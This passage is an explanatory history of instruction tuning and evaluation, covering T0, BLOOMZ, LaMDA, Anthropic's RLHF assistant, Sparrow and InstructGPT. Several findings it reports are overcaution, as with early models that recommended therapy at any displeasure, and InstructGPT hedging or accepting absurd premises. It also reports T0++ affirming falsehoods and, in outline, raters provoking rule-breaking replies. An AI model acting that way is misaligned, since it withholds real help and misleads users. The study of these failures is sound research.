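A three-billion-parameter version of T0 also made clear gains on CoPA and StoryCloze, although it stayed at chance on ANLI. FLAN's tuning, by contrast, had harmed models of up to eight billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues thought T5's masked pretraining might explain the difference, and BigScience later tested that idea.

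### What the score left out

Contributors to P3 could also write prompts that changed a dataset's original task, for example by asking for a document that would fit a given summary, or a plausible question for a given answer. More than a quarter of T0's training prompts did this, and adding them raised the median score on most of the held-out datasets. Sanh and colleagues left such prompts out of the evaluation because the results could not be compared with the datasets' published metrics and baselines. For example, a summarization dataset has reference summaries, but there is no agreed way to score an invented article. As with Natural Instructions, the researchers chose which requests to test based on the scores available, even though the training data was broader.

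Sanh and colleagues also dropped LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage without a list of options. T0 scored 19% on the standard version and 41% with GPT-3's prompt and version of the text, compared with 72.5% for a GPT-3 model of similar size. They had reasonable grounds for leaving it out, since LAMBADA was unlike their other completion tasks and GPT-3 had probably seen much of its text in pretraining. Still, the omission removed a test in which the model had to produce its own answer, and none of the 11 remaining datasets requires a piece of writing.

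A few informal questions revealed problems that the main scores did not. T0++ answered yes when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. Human ratings of a model trained on T0's data did not appear until 2022, when OpenAI published them.

### Did T0 understand its instructions?

Albert Webson, one of T0's lead researchers, was also studying whether models read prompts as instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for entailment questions. Some asked whether one text followed from the other, while others put an irrelevant sentence between the two texts or asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. A model that reads prompts as instructions should do much worse at entailment when the prompt asks for something different.

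In the zero-shot test on RTE, the small T0 model did about as well with misleading prompts as with proper ones. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did worse with irrelevant and wildly misleading prompts, but not with mildly misleading ones such as a question about paraphrase. Only T0++ did significantly worse with every kind of bad prompt. Even so, T0++ scored 78% with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper prompts. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would have scored 52.7%. Webson and Pavlick worried that an "illusion of instruction following" could mislead ordinary users into thinking a model had understood them.

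The models performed far worse with no text around the two sentences, so they were not simply ignoring the prompts. Webson and Pavlick had also assumed, wrongly, that people would fail when given irrelevant instructions. In the follow-up *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues gave similar prompts to people recruited online. With an irrelevant sentence about Middle English in the prompt, people answered the entailment question correctly 79% of the time, close to T0++'s 83%. A model's success with irrelevant prompts is therefore weak evidence that it fails to understand instructions.

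People and models did respond differently to misleading prompts. Webson and colleagues chose examples where the prompt's question and the entailment question had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored zero on entailment. T0++ scored 100% on entailment, so it got the prompt's question wrong every time. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than T0++ did, though its results varied widely. The experiment covered only entailment, which people may treat as the default task when they see two sentences and no useful instruction.

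Sanh and colleagues knew of the first study and chose to "remain agnostic as to why prompts support generalization". They claimed only that prompts were a natural format for multitask training and that this training improved scores on held-out tasks. Their evidence supports that claim, and their test did not require a stronger one. Under rank classification, a model gets the same credit whether it follows the question or sees two sentences and falls back on entailment, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who types a new request.

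Later work by Kung and Peng adds to the doubt. Their finding that models do almost as well with stripped-down instructions also held for T0's training data. When they had T0 generate answers freely on a later benchmark, only 65% of its answers to classification questions were permitted labels. Restricting it to those labels raised its accuracy from 34% to 51%. T0 often had the information to choose the right label but did not output a permitted one, and rank classification hides that weakness.

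### Choosing an architecture by held-out tasks

BigScience was also planning a model with 176 billion parameters, and it needed to settle the design before paying for the training. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, compared the options on T0's held-out tasks and a second benchmark of 31 datasets. They tested three architectures:

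- a causal decoder like GPT-3, in which each token can use only the tokens before it
- a non-causal decoder, in which the tokens of the prompt can also use later parts of the prompt
- an encoder-decoder like T5

The researchers pretrained each architecture on 168 billion tokens, once by predicting the text that comes next and once by masked language modelling. They then tuned the models on T0's training data.

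The best design depended on whether the model had received this tuning. Before tuning, all three designs performed at chance on T0's tasks. On the second benchmark, the causal decoder led with 44.2%, compared with 39.9% for the encoder-decoder and about 33% for guessing. After tuning, the encoder-decoder with masked pretraining scored highest on both benchmarks, and by a large margin on T0's. This supported Sanh and colleagues' suspicion that T5's pretraining had helped T0.

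The choice of test tasks also affected the comparison. Causal decoders did much better on the datasets that were not in T0's test set, largely because those datasets included LAMBADA.

Wang, Roberts and colleagues cautioned that the winning model "may not be suitable for many open-ended generative tasks". They did not test this directly, since both of their benchmarks measure accuracy. They proposed using separate models for open-ended writing and benchmark tasks. A team could pretrain a causal decoder for generating text, then give a copy further masked training and tune it for held-out tasks. Training both would take about 1.3 times as much compute as training one.

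BigScience built its large model, BLOOM, as a causal decoder instead of using the design that won T0's test. Most developers have since chosen causal decoders too, though it is less clear whether they were right. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, compared models of up to about eight billion parameters and found that decoder-only models made better use of computing power in pretraining. But after tuning on FLAN data, encoder-decoders did as well or better on a range of tasks and took less computing power to run.

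### BLOOMZ and the pull towards short answers

Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues extended T0's method to 46 languages in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (November 2022). They added translation, programming and other tasks to P3 and tuned two families of models on the result, producing BLOOMZ from BLOOM and mT0 from a multilingual version of T5. The main test was again accuracy on held-out entailment, coreference and sentence-completion tasks.

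The method worked well by that measure. Tuning BLOOM on English data alone improved its sentence-completion scores in other languages by more than half. The 13-billion-parameter mT0 beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ on three of four held-out datasets when the prompts were in English, but BLOOMZ did better on entailment. Sutawika and colleagues credited mT0's results to its architecture and masked pretraining, which fits the earlier comparison, but also to its longer pretraining.

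Sutawika and colleagues also tracked how well the models wrote. As tuning went on, accuracy on the language-understanding tasks kept rising, but scores for translation and summarization jumped at the start and then fell. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have kept training after the writing scores had peaked.

The tuned models had learned to write short answers. On HumanEval, a test in which a model completes a Python function from a description, BLOOMZ wrote 70% fewer characters than BLOOM. With one attempt per problem, the success rate was 15.5% for BLOOM, 12.1% for BLOOMZ, and 6.1% for a version tuned only on P3, which contains no code.

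Sutawika and colleagues traced the bias to the training data, where most answers were no longer than a sentence. They had also weighted the training so that a one-word answer counted as much as a full translation. Adding long tasks, giving them more weight or stopping earlier all led to longer answers and slightly better scores. Preventing the model from ending its answer before a minimum length worked best. It raised the score on one translation task by nine BLEU points, so the model could evidently translate better than its short answers had indicated.

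The benchmark datasets that made the test easy to score also supplied most of the training examples, and rank classification could not detect that a model stopped too soon. The held-out-task goal did not by itself cause the bias toward short answers, because a collection with longer answers could have served it too. Length was also not the only problem, as mT0 answered with a question when Sutawika and colleagues asked it for an explanation.

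## LaMDA and early assistants: models judged by people

One group at Google made FLAN by tuning a 137-billion-parameter model on benchmark datasets, while another trained a model of the same size for conversation. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting chatbot, which the group evaluated by asking people to rate its replies. Maarten Bosma, Vincent Zhao and Quoc Le worked on both projects. LaMDA's reported pretraining text, at 2.81 trillion tokens, is slightly larger than that of FLAN's base model, so the two projects may not have started from identical models.

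### What LaMDA's raters looked for

Thoppilan and colleagues used human ratings because automatic dialogue scores such as BLEU and ROUGE may not match human judgement. They took two of their criteria from Meena, an earlier Google chatbot described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). A reply is sensible if it fits the conversation and does not contradict anything said earlier. It is specific if it would not fit many other conversations equally well. "Me too" is a sensible reply to "I love Eurovision", but not a specific one. The second criterion was necessary because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scored 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models.

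In the Meena study, raters judged chatbots to be more humanlike when their replies were more sensible (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit) and more specific (R² = 0.89). This supports using sensibleness and specificity to measure human likeness, but a human-sounding reply may still be useless.

Thoppilan and colleagues added three criteria:

- Interesting: the reply would probably catch someone's attention, or is witty or insightful.
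- Safe: the reply breaks none of a list of rules, which cover medical and financial advice, slurs and conspiracy theories, among other things.
- Grounded: an authoritative source supports what the reply claims about the outside world.

The groundedness score covers only replies that make claims about the external world, so a chatbot could raise its score by making fewer such claims. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore also reported the share of all replies that made supported claims.

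Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, on any topic and 14 to 30 turns long, to collect training data for the first three ratings. Five other people rated each reply, and it counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three agreed. The safety data came from another 8,000 conversations and the groundedness data from about 5,000. Together these data made up less than 0.001% of the amount used for pretraining, but Thoppilan and colleagues describe collecting them as expensive and slow.

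They trained LaMDA to predict these ratings for its own candidate replies. The system discards candidates with a low predicted safety rating and picks the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a dull reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, for a weighted total of 3.1, and a livelier one has 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, for a weighted total of 3.6. The system picks the livelier reply even though it is a little less likely to make sense.

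To improve groundedness, crowdworkers looked up the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found. LaMDA learned to imitate both steps. In one conversation, its first draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The final reply, written after a search, omitted the claim and mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement.

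Raters judged 92.3% of the finished LaMDA model's replies sensible. Of the replies that made factual claims, 73.2% were grounded. Enlarging the base model improved the quality of its replies but had little effect on their safety, while fine-tuning improved every rating. Raters also found LaMDA's replies more interesting than crowdworkers' replies, though the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to be interesting.

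Thoppilan and colleagues also measured helpfulness in two roles. In one, the model played Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain, and in the other it recommended music. A reply counted as helpful only if its information was correct and the user found it useful. In the Everest role, 65% of LaMDA's replies were helpful, compared with 18% for the base model. In the music role, 57% of LaMDA's replies were helpful, compared with 31% for the base model. The base model stayed in character about 85% of the time, so the main problem was the content of its replies. The test covered only 600 turns of conversation across the four combinations of model and role.

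### Two definitions of success

Wei and colleagues judged FLAN by whether it gave the right answer on kinds of task missing from its training. Thoppilan and colleagues held out no kinds of task. They wanted LaMDA to reply well in conversations on any subject, and they had people judge the replies. A correct one-word answer would get full marks on most of FLAN's benchmarks, but LaMDA's raters would probably have rated it uninteresting.

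The two papers do not show which model was better overall. No one rated FLAN's replies in conversation, and Thoppilan and colleagues did not check whether fine-tuning had changed LaMDA's benchmark scores. LaMDA's main quality test took far more human work than FLAN's. It used 1,477 conversations, and five people rated each reply, producing almost 7,400 sets of ratings for every version of the model.

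### A helpful, honest and harmless assistant

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic proposed a goal broader than good conversation. They wanted a model that could help with any task involving text while being "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task efficiently, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, such as building a website in assembly language. An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive remarks and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that these criteria are partly subjective and can conflict.

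Their first assistant needed no new training. They placed a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each user's request, and tested this on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

One test consisted of about 200 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, which the researchers wrote themselves. The program chose the answer a with the higher value of

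log [P(a | request) / P(a)]

Dividing by P(a) keeps the score from favouring answers that are probable regardless of the request. As in T0's rank classification, the model never writes an answer. The models did best in the honesty category, which Askell and colleagues found "a bit ironic" because the same models made up information when people talked to them.

For the other main test, contractors from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, asked for help with tasks of their own choosing. Two models answered each message and the contractor picked the more helpful and honest answer. Askell and colleagues turned about 6,000 such choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If one model leads another by Δ points, its expected win rate is

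1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons. Scores rose steadily as models grew from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the contractors' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. Preference evaluation could therefore miss real differences too, especially between strong models.

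Askell and colleagues also looked for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by making a model behave well. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, it slightly lowered scores at all sizes.

### Learning from comparisons

Askell and colleagues used a prompt, but they also found that when answers vary by degrees in quality, a model trained to rank them is much better at picking out good ones than a model trained to imitate good examples. OpenAI had already used such rankings to train a model to write summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked paid labelers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, then used their choices to train a language model with RLHF.

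Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way over the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the references. Some of the benefit came from writing longer summaries. In a separate comparison of 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods.

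The study also found that ROUGE became less informative as summaries improved, which is a reason for caution when using it to test instruction-tuned models. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from models trained by imitation, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time. For summaries from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

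In April 2022, Anthropic applied the same approach to its assistant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for advice, information or help with a task and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

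Their preference model gives each reply a score r, trained so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A reply that scores one point more than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. The researchers used these scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. For about five weeks, they also gave crowdworkers a newly trained model roughly every week and added the resulting comparisons to the data.

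Crowdworkers preferred the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant to hired professional writers about 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because the writers had also written the requests, many of which were easy, and most readers would miss some of the model's mistakes. The crowdworkers were not especially careful about facts and often preferred replies with broken web links. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, while Stiennon and colleagues had reported 77% for summaries. Anthropic had not screened its workers for agreement, and agreeing on the best reply to an arbitrary request may also be harder than agreeing on the best summary.

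The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflicted. Models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful replies. Some earlier models had the opposite problem and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data, in which workers had marked the worst replies to harmful requests but had not shown the models good ones.

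### The assistant's benchmark scores

Bai and colleagues also tested the assistant on ordinary benchmarks, including LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the prompt contained no worked examples, training on human feedback raised the scores of the two largest models on every benchmark except TriviaQA. Smaller models got worse, as they had with FLAN. However, the feedback came mostly from conversations with the 52-billion-parameter model and may have suited small models poorly.

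Bai and colleagues had not trained the assistant on these benchmarks, so the results suggest that preference training can also improve zero-shot performance on other tasks. This test was less strict than FLAN's, because no one removed conversations that resembled the benchmark tasks. The gains were modest. On a programming benchmark, putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt did slightly better than training on human feedback.

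Anthropic's researchers argued that a truly helpful model should do as well from an instruction alone as an ordinary model does with worked examples, and said that theirs was "very far" from this. Wei and colleagues had made much the same comparison between zero-shot FLAN and few-shot GPT-3. Anthropic treated this comparison as one of several measures of helpfulness, along with people's opinions of the replies.

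### Sparrow, BlenderBot and access to human data

DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 rules for its dialogue agent Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave each rater one rule, such as not offering financial advice, and asked them to make Sparrow break it. The raters succeeded in 8% of conversations. The researchers limited Sparrow to answering questions partly because success is easier to define for that task than for casual chat.

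Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) at Facebook, now Meta, had already used human judges in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* to assess how engaging and how human their BlenderBot models seemed. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced a version with 175 billion parameters, internet access and a long-term memory. Meta put it on a public web page so that it could learn from conversations with ordinary users.

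OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepMind all paid people to judge their models' replies, though Google also used employees and volunteers. BlenderBot 3 was open to the public, whereas Google presented LaMDA as a method for building later products. OpenAI also used requests from its customers for InstructGPT in 2022.

The companies made some of their human data public. Google told participants that it would not release their conversations, but Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published 64,832 comparisons of summaries in 2020, and Anthropic released its helpfulness data in 2022. Meta released the weights and code of BlenderBot 3 and planned to publish the conversations it collected. Bai and colleagues complained that many alignment researchers did not share such data, and argued that companies should keep it separate from commercial data so that others could use it. When FLAN and T0 came out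 in autumn 2021, academic groups could download OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, but Anthropic's comparisons of general assistant replies were not yet public.

### Dialogue research as a separate field

Academics, like companies, judged conversations. Academic teams built chatbots for the Alexa Prize, an industry-sponsored competition to create a "socialbot" for Amazon's Echo speaker. Researchers call such systems open-domain chatbots because they are meant to talk about anything, but *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) notes that some work uses the term for social rather than task-oriented conversation. Academic work on instruction tuning, by contrast, tested models on many tasks but hardly any conversation.

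A chatbot could hold a pleasant conversation and still fail at simple tasks. In one test from *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022), a tester offered to teach Facebook's Blender to make lentil soup. Blender said that it loved soup and would like to learn. The tester told it to start with two cups of lentils, but Blender replied that it had never had lentil soup. It later asked for the tester's favourite recipe and praised lentils as a meat substitute. Blender said no when the tester finally asked whether it wanted the recipe.

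## InstructGPT: FLAN and T0 training data judged on users' requests

In March 2022, OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which seems to be the first paper to test academic instruction-tuning data on requests from a product's users. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and had hired labelers compare the answers with those of InstructGPT, OpenAI's own instruction-following model. They held out customers instead of kinds of task, so the test requests came from people whose prompts were not in InstructGPT's training data.

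### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

InstructGPT started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning on these answers produced the SFT model. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which predicts people's preferences in RLHF, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts.

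The labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. In one example, GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece and replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

### The same base model with FLAN and T0 data

For the comparison, Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on the data for T0++, the T0 model with the largest training set. FLAN's collection had 1.2 million examples and T0's had 96 million, so they cut T0's to about a million.

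The InstructGPT paper compared FLAN's and T0's training data, rather than the original models, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on each dataset. Google had built FLAN on a different base model, and T0 was an encoder-decoder much smaller than GPT-3. Using GPT-3 for both made the comparison more even, but may have put T0's data at a disadvantage, since BigScience found that this data worked best with an encoder-decoder.

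From each training run, Ouyang and colleagues kept the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, whose answers to a separate set of customer prompts got the highest reward-model score. For both FLAN and T0, this checkpoint had been trained on 896,000 examples. The score had levelled off after about 400,000 FLAN examples, so more training on the same data would probably not have helped. If anything, this selection method favoured the FLAN and T0 models, because the reward model was trained to predict the preferences of the labelers who would judge the test.

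All the models in the table have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 without added examples | 85% ± 3 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 78% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 79% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | SFT model | 73% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | SFT model | 30% ± 2 |
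| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | SFT model | 27% ± 2 |

Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7. Tuning GPT-3 on almost 900,000 benchmark examples from FLAN or T0 raised its ratings on OpenAI's requests about as much as giving it a few-shot prompt. To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they used whichever text led to the highest reward model score.

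Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 versions as "slightly worse" than the SFT model. The two versions' win rates of 30% and 27% suggest a larger gap, unless the labelers recorded a great many ties.

### Why the SFT model matters

InstructGPT differed from the FLAN and T0 versions in both its training examples and its training method, so its wins over them are, on their own, weak evidence about academic data. The SFT model differed from them mainly in its examples. Like the FLAN and T0 versions, it started from the same GPT-3 and learned by imitating example answers, without reinforcement learning. It did better with about 13,000 examples than the other two did with 896,000.

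The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of the two effects. If the SFT model won the other 70% of its comparisons with the FLAN version, it led by about 150 points. InstructGPT's 73% against the SFT model is a lead of about 175 points. By this estimate, the change of data mattered almost as much as reinforcement learning. Adding the two leads gives InstructGPT a predicted win rate of 87% against the FLAN version, but its win rate in the direct comparison was 78%.

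The SFT model's lead is hard to explain by long answers or a large supply of user data. Only 1,430 of its 12,725 training prompts came from customers, and labelers wrote the rest. Half of the labelers' answers to their own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and half of their answers to customers' prompts had 39 or fewer. The model may have benefited because the team that wrote its example answers also judged the test.

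### What OpenAI's customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the customer prompts in the reward-model data by use. The table lists the resulting figures beside the closest of the 12 clusters into which Wei and colleagues grouped FLAN's datasets, though the matches are approximate.

| Use | Share of prompts | Closest FLAN clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Structured data to text |
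| Open question answering | 12.4% | Closed-book question answering |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | None |
| Chat | 8.4% | None |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translation |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarization |
| Classification | 3.5% | Sentiment, entailment, paraphrase |
| Other | 3.5% | None |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Reading comprehension |
| Extraction | 1.9% | Reading comprehension |

OpenAI's "open" questions, such as who built the Statue of Liberty, come without a text to consult. FLAN's researchers instead called this "closed-book" question answering. OpenAI's "closed" questions come with a passage or a list of options.

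Generation and brainstorming together made up about 57% of the prompts. The researchers' invented but realistic examples include a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents, rap lyrics about a news article, and five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Classification and both kinds of question answering made up about 18%. By contrast, only translation, summarization and structured data to text in FLAN's list mainly involve writing. T0's training tasks similarly included multiple-choice questions, questions answered by copying from a passage, and paraphrase detection. All four of its held-out tasks had fixed answers to choose from.

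Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for InstructGPT's lead. First, researchers designed public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, while most customers wanted other kinds of tasks. Second, public datasets have trouble covering a wide range of inputs, at least of the kind that real users care about. For example, a dataset may contain thousands of film reviews to classify but nothing like a request to cancel a subscription.

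The first reason fits the usage table well, but the lists of tasks make the gap look slightly larger than it is. Both collections included prompts that reversed a dataset's task, so both models were trained on some open-ended writing. The style of the answers may also have mattered. Contributors to T0's prompts had to include only the answer itself, and labelers who expect a helpful assistant may find such replies curt even when they are correct. An overall win rate cannot separate these causes.

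The usage table is a better argument against the choice of test than against the training data, because a benchmark average built from entailment, coreference and multiple-choice questions leaves out more than half of what these customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues still wanted models to be able to do the academic tasks, and suggested that the most broadly capable model would learn from both kinds of data. InstructGPT already combined them to a small extent. Its reward model started from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on nine public datasets, including entailment and reading comprehension, although other starting points gave similar results.

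### The alignment tax on benchmarks

Reinforcement learning made labelers like InstructGPT's answers more but lowered several of its benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues call this drop an "alignment tax", a term Anthropic's researchers had used earlier. The table gives zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD and DROP are reading comprehension tests, and DROP also requires counting or comparing numbers in the passage.

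| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, version 2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (% correct) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

InstructGPT differs from the "RLHF only" model because its training also included ordinary pretraining text. Let r(x, y) be the predicted reward for answer y to request x, π(y | x) the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability that it had before reinforcement learning. If z is a piece of pretraining text, the training maximizes

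average of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first average rewards answers that people are likely to prefer and penalizes drift from the starting model, with β controlling the penalty. The last term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. Setting γ to zero gives the "RLHF only" model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on the labelers' preferences. Strengthening the penalty was less effective, since even a β 100 times the usual value did not restore the benchmark scores in a test on the smallest model.

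Some of the loss was probably due to format, since F1 penalizes a full sentence when the reference is two words long. On DROP, the SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3 when given only an instruction, but the two scored about the same (35.9 and 35.3) when the prompt included worked examples that showed what an answer should look like. Format does not explain all of the loss, because even with worked examples the "RLHF only" model scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 13 BLEU points below it in translation.

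Reinforcement learning did raise accuracy by more than ten points on RTE, an entailment dataset that Sanh and colleagues held out of T0's training. InstructGPT's 66.8% was still well below the much smaller T0's median of 81.2%, although the prompts were different. InstructGPT later also scored below a smaller academic model on Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of 1,616 tasks. The models' ranking depended heavily on whether researchers counted correct labels or asked labelers to judge responses to customers' requests.

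In April 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that training on human feedback had raised nearly all the zero-shot benchmark scores of Anthropic's largest models, so a drop in benchmark scores was not an inevitable result of such training.

### Whose requests, and whose preferences

OpenAI's test favoured the company's own models in some ways. The prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. InstructGPT had been trained on similar requests from other customers, whereas the FLAN and T0 versions had not.

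Ouyang and colleagues saw the same problem in their comparison with GPT-3, so they ran a second test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These were often text for the model to continue, such as the first lines of a story or a half-finished list of baby names. The labelers still clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But the published scores for the FLAN and T0 versions come from the InstructGPT prompts, so the second test does not show how much the choice of prompts lowered those scores.

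For most of the project, OpenAI picked customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. More than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues left out requests from finished products that ran on OpenAI's models because they could get informed consent more easily in the Playground. The usage table therefore shows what early adopters were experimenting with, which may differ from what the wider public would have wanted.

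Labelers judged the answers by OpenAI's rules. The researchers had selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings of answers, and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For the final test, the researchers told labelers that truth and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. In borderline cases, labelers were to consider which answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". That is a reasonable standard for a commercial assistant, but nobody had built FLAN's or T0's data to meet it. The instructions also told labelers to mark down rambling, so they did not simply favour long answers.

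Despite its high win rate, InstructGPT could hedge or accept a false premise. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that no one could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the pumpkin's material. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told labelers to reward modesty about uncertain claims. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories.

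Other evidence makes it less likely that the results reflect only one small team's taste. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Labelers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons in the first group and 77% in the second. However, both groups came from the same contracting firms, and the labelers had to guess what customers wanted because they had not written the requests themselves.

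Together, these biases could explain some, and perhaps much, of the gap between the SFT model and the other two. They do not affect the usage table in the same way, because customers would still have asked mostly for writing and ideas even if fairer judging had produced a tie.

OpenAI's way of collecting prompts may also help explain why academic groups used benchmarks. Customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3 because it did not follow them well. OpenAI therefore paid labelers to write the first prompts, released an early InstructGPT model in 2021, and collected what people typed into it. Training the largest InstructGPT from GPT-3 took less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining, but a university group without a product had no comparable way to find out what users would ask.

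### What people ask ChatGPT

ChatGPT has since provided a much larger record of requests. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, and no one read the messages. The sample covers adults with personal accounts and leaves out company plans. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

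Three topics accounted for almost 80% of the messages. "Practical guidance", which includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas, stayed at about 29%. Writing fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages.

OpenAI has continued the series. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1%, and that writing was down to 21.4%. Requests to make or analyse images and other media had reached 8.8%. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI has recalculated the earlier months from a larger sample. These shares are therefore not directly comparable with those in the 2025 study.

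Users' requests still differ from the academic task lists of 2021, though the mismatch has changed. About half of the requests in September 2026 were for practical guidance or writing, and few of those have a single correct answer. Many different workout plans could suit someone with a bad knee, for example, so comparing a plan with a reference plan would be a poor way to judge its quality. OpenAI's categories from 2022 and 2025 differ too much to show whether the share of open-ended requests has grown or shrunk.

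Two of the changes bring everyday use closer to older language tasks. Requests for information, which resemble question answering, had become much more common by mid-2025. About two-thirds of the writing requests in the study by Chatterji and colleagues asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarize or otherwise work on text the user supplied, and FLAN's data had included translation and summarization from the start. Only a minority asked for something entirely new, like the stories and advertisements that stood out among OpenAI's examples in 2022.

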